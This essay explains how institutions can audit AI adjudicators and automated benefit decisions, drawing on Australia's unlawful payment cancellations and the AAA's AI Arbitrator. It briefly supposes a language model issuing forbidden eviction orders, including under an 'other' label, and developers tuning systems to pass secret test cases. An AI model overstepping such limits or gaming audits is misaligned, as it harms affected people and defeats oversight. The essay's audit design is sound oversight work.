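The system should block the AI from issuing outcomes reserved for humans, as well as keep records of what it issues. For instance, the software can hold an eviction order until a judge has signed in and entered reasons. The block should apply at the step where the order takes effect, because a language model instructed not to order evictions may still do so. Auditors can test the block by submitting invented cases that ought to trigger it. They should also read a sample of outcomes labelled "other", since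 an eviction could be recorded there if it is worded as an order to "hand over the keys by Friday".

Limits can also block cases they should allow. The American Arbitration Association reported in July 2026 that it had fixed a fault in its AI Arbitrator platform. The platform had rejected California addresses in non-binding cases, although only binding arbitration was unavailable in California. Another fault had let respondents continue with a case after a missed deadline had closed it.

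### Australia's automatic benefit cancellations

Two recent reviews of an Australian benefits system show how an automated system can break a limit for years without anyone noticing. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks can lose their payments. The last penalty is cancellation, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

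Until April 2022, the law said the authorities "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the word to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. It made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the government paused them in July 2024.

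The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) compared the amended law with what the two responsible agencies did. The Ombudsman's staff questioned the agencies and examined their emails, procedures and quality checks. They found that Services Australia, which pays the benefits, had asked about the removal of "must" while the bill was in draft and called it "critically important" to discuss. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) answered that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia did not pursue the matter.

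Both agencies had quality checks, but the staff who did them assumed the automation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the same system for the department. Its review was advisory and did not follow formal auditing standards, but it examined the software more closely. Reviewers compared the legislation with the system's rules and logic, studied technical documents and interviewed staff. In the *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte reported finding no evidence that the software had ever had a function for exercising the discretion.

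Deloitte also looked at three other incidents, which affected 1,326 people. In two of them, the code worked as designed, but the design misstated the policy. Ordinary software testing would have missed these errors because it compares the code with the design. Department staff caused the third incident while repairing an earlier fault.

In the clearest failure of a block, the department paused a second kind of cancellation in September 2024, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments. An order to stop has no effect until someone has built it into the software and tested it.

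Auditors could have found the original fault by drawing ten cancelled cases and asking for the official's reasons for cancelling instead of sparing the person. None of the ten would have had any. But the auditors would have had to check the cases against the statute, because the agencies' procedures contained the same mistake as the software.

In its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, DEWR promised to carry out the recommendations. By December 1, 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman still considered the compensation process unfair because people had to find old records to claim further losses from the government's error. The government later announced A$44 million to repair the framework, largely for human decision-makers, according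 to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

### Claims bunched just below a cap

Perfect compliance with a value cap may only mean that claimants have learned to keep their claims below it. A single claim for $9,900 under a $10,000 cap doesn't prove this, but a pattern across many claims can.

Economists call an excess of cases near a threshold bunching. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers split payments to stay below the sums that trigger bank alerts, describes the usual way to measure it. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the cases further from the threshold, uses it to estimate how many cases would lie near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it, and then counts the excess. This works if people move their figures in only one direction and by a limited amount, and if the distribution would have no jump at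 the threshold without avoidance.

Suppose a machine may decide claims of up to $10,000:

| Sum claimed | Claims expected from the curve | Claims filed |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 to $9,500 | 105 | 107 |
| $9,500 to $10,000 | 100 | 240 |
| $10,000 to $10,500 | 95 | 60 |
| $10,500 to $11,000 | 90 | 88 |

There are 140 more claims than expected just below the cap and 35 fewer than expected just above it. If claimants had only reduced their claims by a few hundred dollars, the two numbers would be about equal. The other 105 claims must have come from further above the cap. They could be 35 disputes worth about $29,000 each, which claimants split into three, or larger claims that people reduced to fit under the cap.

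A quick check is to compare the number of claims just above the cap with the number just below it. Without manipulation, a claim very close to the cap is about as likely to fall on one side as the other. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a guide to statistical methods for data with cut-offs, illustrates the test with a split of 53 to 47. With even odds, a split at least that uneven would occur about six times in ten, so it isn't evidence of manipulation. A split of 240 to 60 would almost never occur by chance.

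Real bunching can be much more extreme. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined public purchasing in Colombia, where a contract's estimated value determines which procedure applies. There were about 49,600 more contracts than expected below the small-purchase threshold, and this excess made up 86 percent of all contracts in the last five percent below it. About 12,600 contracts were exactly at the threshold, which the law allows, but the excess was still 82 percent without them. The thresholds varied by public body and year, so a preference for one round number can't explain the result.

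Some bunching of claims just below an AI adjudicator's cap would be innocent. Builders may often quote $9,900, and a claimant may lawfully give up the excess to get a faster decision. The auditor can check whether the bunching existed before the cap, or whether it moves when the cap changes. To find claims that were split to stay under the cap, the auditor then has to search for cases with the same parties, contract and dates. Bunching just above the cap would suggest that claimants are inflating claims to avoid the AI adjudicator.

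### Deciding a random sample again

To check whether a cap is still set at the right level, the institution needs to know the machine's current error rate. It can estimate this by having qualified people decide a random sample of finished cases from the parties' documents, without seeing the machine's decisions.

Suppose auditors re-decide 1,000 of 50,000 cases and find that the machine got 5 percent wrong. The standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.4 points either way. The true error rate is therefore probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, or about 1,800 to 3,200 wrong decisions in the year.

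The margin of error depends on the number of cases in the sample and very little on the share of all decisions they represent. A sample of 1,000 would be almost as informative about five million decisions as about a smaller number. Small institutions therefore have trouble getting a precise estimate. If an arbitration provider with 500 cases a year re-decides 100 of them, the margin is roughly four percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good year from a bad one.

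A simple random sample also contains few cases near the cap, which matter most in deciding whether to raise it. The auditor can sample more of these cases and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

### Why each case needs two humans

The 5 percent in this example is an error rate, but an auditor who compares the machine with one human can measure only how often the two disagree. When they do, the human may be wrong, or the law may allow both answers. Any machine would have seemed to make many errors if it were compared with one of the Texas bail magistrates, who agreed with each other on only about 55 percent of similar cases.

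Having a second human decide the same cases independently shows how much disagreement is normal. Take cases with a yes-or-no answer, and let *h* be the human error rate and *m* the machine's. Two people disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if their mistakes are unrelated:

- **Disagreement between two humans** = 2*h*(1 − *h*)
- **Disagreement between machine and human** = *m* + *h* − 2*mh*

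If each human errs in 8 percent of cases and the machine errs in 5 percent, the two humans disagree with each other in 14.7 percent of cases, and the machine disagrees with each human in 12.2 percent. An auditor who used one human and counted every disagreement as a machine error would report an error rate of 12.2 percent, more than double the true rate of 5 percent. An auditor who has both disagreement rates can calculate the true error rates for the humans and the machine.

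This calculation fails when something like a forged receipt misleads all three, because they then agree on the wrong answer. It is safer for a senior panel to settle every case in which the three answers differ, plus a few in which they match. On these figures, the panel would receive about 196 of the 1,000 cases.

At $1,500 per human decision, the audit would cost $3 million, not counting the panel's time. That is about 4 percent of the $70 million the institution saves by using the machine for 50,000 cases, based on the costs in the earlier examples.

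Auditors should telephone some of the people in the sample, because rereading a file cannot reveal evidence that is missing from it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that, in three months of 2024, Services Australia interviewed job seekers whose outside employment service providers had set their required tasks. Services Australia found that 51 percent could not meet those requirements, and in 60 percent of these cases the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before.

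### Matched pairs and model updates

An auditor can look for unequal treatment with a matched-pair test, which runs the same file twice and changes only a protected trait, such as a name that suggests the claimant's ethnicity. Suppose the result changes in 30 of 500 pairs, and the claimant with the minority name does worse in 24 of those 30. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The auditor should also run some files twice without any change, to see how often the result changes anyway.

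The test is precise, but it can't detect harm that arises before a case reaches the software. First Nations people were 46 percent of those whose payments the Australian system unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16 percent of those using the employment service. The software cancelled the payment of anyone with a recorded failure and no accepted excuse, so changing a name in the file would probably have made no difference. Auditors therefore also have to compare results between groups.

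After an update to the system, the institution should run a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions and count how many results change. Comparing award rates is not enough, because if 40 of 1,000 refusals become awards and 40 awards become refusals, the rate stays the same while 80 people get a different answer. Caputo adds that agencies should test whether the system now relies on different factors, because that affects what evidence people need to send.

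The test cases have to stay secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them. The institution also has to know when the system is updated. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, a March 2026 interview with Didia, notes that many organisations can't tell which models their tools run on. A contract with the supplier should therefore require notice and allow time for testing before any change.

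### Why overturn rates mislead

The overturn rate is the easiest statistic to collect because it needs no extra decisions, but few wronged people appeal, and reviewers may defer to the draft. If reviewers change only 2 percent of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading them.

When reviewers change few drafts, auditors can test whether the drafts are sound or the reviewers are missing mistakes. They mix in drafts with known mistakes and remove these test drafts before anyone acts on them. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted mistakes, or 30 percent, and change 3 percent of the real drafts. If all those changes were justified and the real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, about 10 percent of the real drafts were wrong, including about 7 percent that reviewers missed.

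Caputo suggests looking for officials who never override the machine, who override it seemingly at random, or who approve cases faster than anyone could check them.

Overturn rates are more useful when somebody investigates every case. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reports from employment service providers that job seekers already in the framework's penalty stage had failed to do a required task. It overturned 27 percent of the reports after talking to the job seeker, for reasons including illness and confusion about the appointment. Because these investigations did not depend on an appeal, the figure is good evidence that the providers, who were human, made poor decisions. The Ombudsman could not establish how the department used the figure.

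### Who audits, and what they publish

Internal auditors have the best access. The American Arbitration Association says its AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. In an interview, Didia describes continuous scoring of the AI Arbitrator's performance and monitoring for deterioration. The interview doesn't give the scores or the levels that would trigger a review. Caputo considers internal audit necessary but insufficient, because internal auditors may share their organisation's blind spots, as they did in Australia.

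Courts can stop a system, but they see only the disputes people bring to them. Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical side of an agency's decision to be reasonable if the agency has followed a defined audit regime, including independent verification. Opponents could still point to specific flaws. The presumption would give agencies a strong reason to pay for audits, but a court might accept an audit that checked the software against the wrong standard. Services Australia's quality checks covered whether legislation supported decisions, yet the unlawful cancellations passed them.

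An ombudsman can investigate a whole system after complaints or on the office's own initiative, but can only recommend changes. The Australian Ombudsman also depended on the department to disclose the problem. The department first briefed the office in November 2024, about 14 months after learning of it.

National audit offices can choose to audit a system before anything has gone wrong. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) is examining automated decisions at Centrelink, the benefits service run by Services Australia, and planned to take evidence from the public until late July 2026. The criteria in ANAO's *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* cover oversight, risk management, transparency and quality checks. None explicitly covers how often the decisions are wrong, which can be measured only by deciding a sample of cases again.

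The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers will have to keep collecting data on how their systems perform, and the institutions that use them will have to monitor their operation and report serious incidents. Both will have to retain the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for auditing the limits, since the Australian fault went unnoticed for 17 months. The Act also leaves most of the log's contents unspecified, so an institution could comply without recording the sum at stake or the time spent on review.

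Outsiders often can't tell that a system exists. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only 17 percent, or about four agencies, disclosed that they automated decisions, according to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

Private arbitration has no ombudsman or national audit office, so publication matters more there. Before the AI Arbitrator's launch, the law firm Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* suggested that parties would want to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the draft in their case, and on what basis. The AAA had not indicated that it would tell them. Awards are usually confidential, but an institution can still publish the cap, the number of cases, the error rate with its margin, and the rate at which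 two humans disagreed. Readers need this information to interpret an accuracy figure.

### How results should move a cap

Finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. The Australian department's IT staff identified one error in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix for more than three years. An institution should therefore decide before the audit how each result will affect the cap.

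It can publish a table in advance. The one below applies the break-even formula, with the costs and human error rate of the earlier example and a harm factor of 1, to the upper 95 percent bound from a sample of 1,000 cases:

| Machine's error rate in the audit | Cap for the next period |
|---|---|
| 8% | about $99,000 |
| 10% | about $39,000 |
| 12% | about $25,000 |
| 14% | about $18,000 |

Officials who dislike the result then have to argue openly for changing the table. Chance alone could move the measured rate by a percentage point or two each year, so the institution might average several audits of the same version before raising the cap, but it should not wait for several audits before lowering it.

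If claims bunch below the value cap, raising the cap only moves the bunch, so it is better to add related claims together and apply the cap to the total. If the machine has even once ordered an outcome reserved for humans, it should stop handling that type of case, whatever its error rate, until someone has repaired the block meant to prevent such orders.

An expiry date on a cap guards against audits that never happen. In the 2022 reforms, Australia's Parliament required the head of the department to adopt digital protections for job seekers but set no deadline. The Ombudsman found that the protections still did not exist more than three years later. If a cap falls to a low default whenever an audit is late, officials who want to keep using the AI have a reason to get the audit done.

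Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed cap. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, a $10,000 cap is worth about $7,400 in today's dollars, and the institution would have to raise it to about $13,400 to keep covering the same cases. An automatic yearly adjustment is reasonable without new evidence about accuracy, because the real stakes stay the same. The institution should announce this adjustment separately from any other increase, so that nobody can present a real expansion of the machine's authority as an inflation adjustment.
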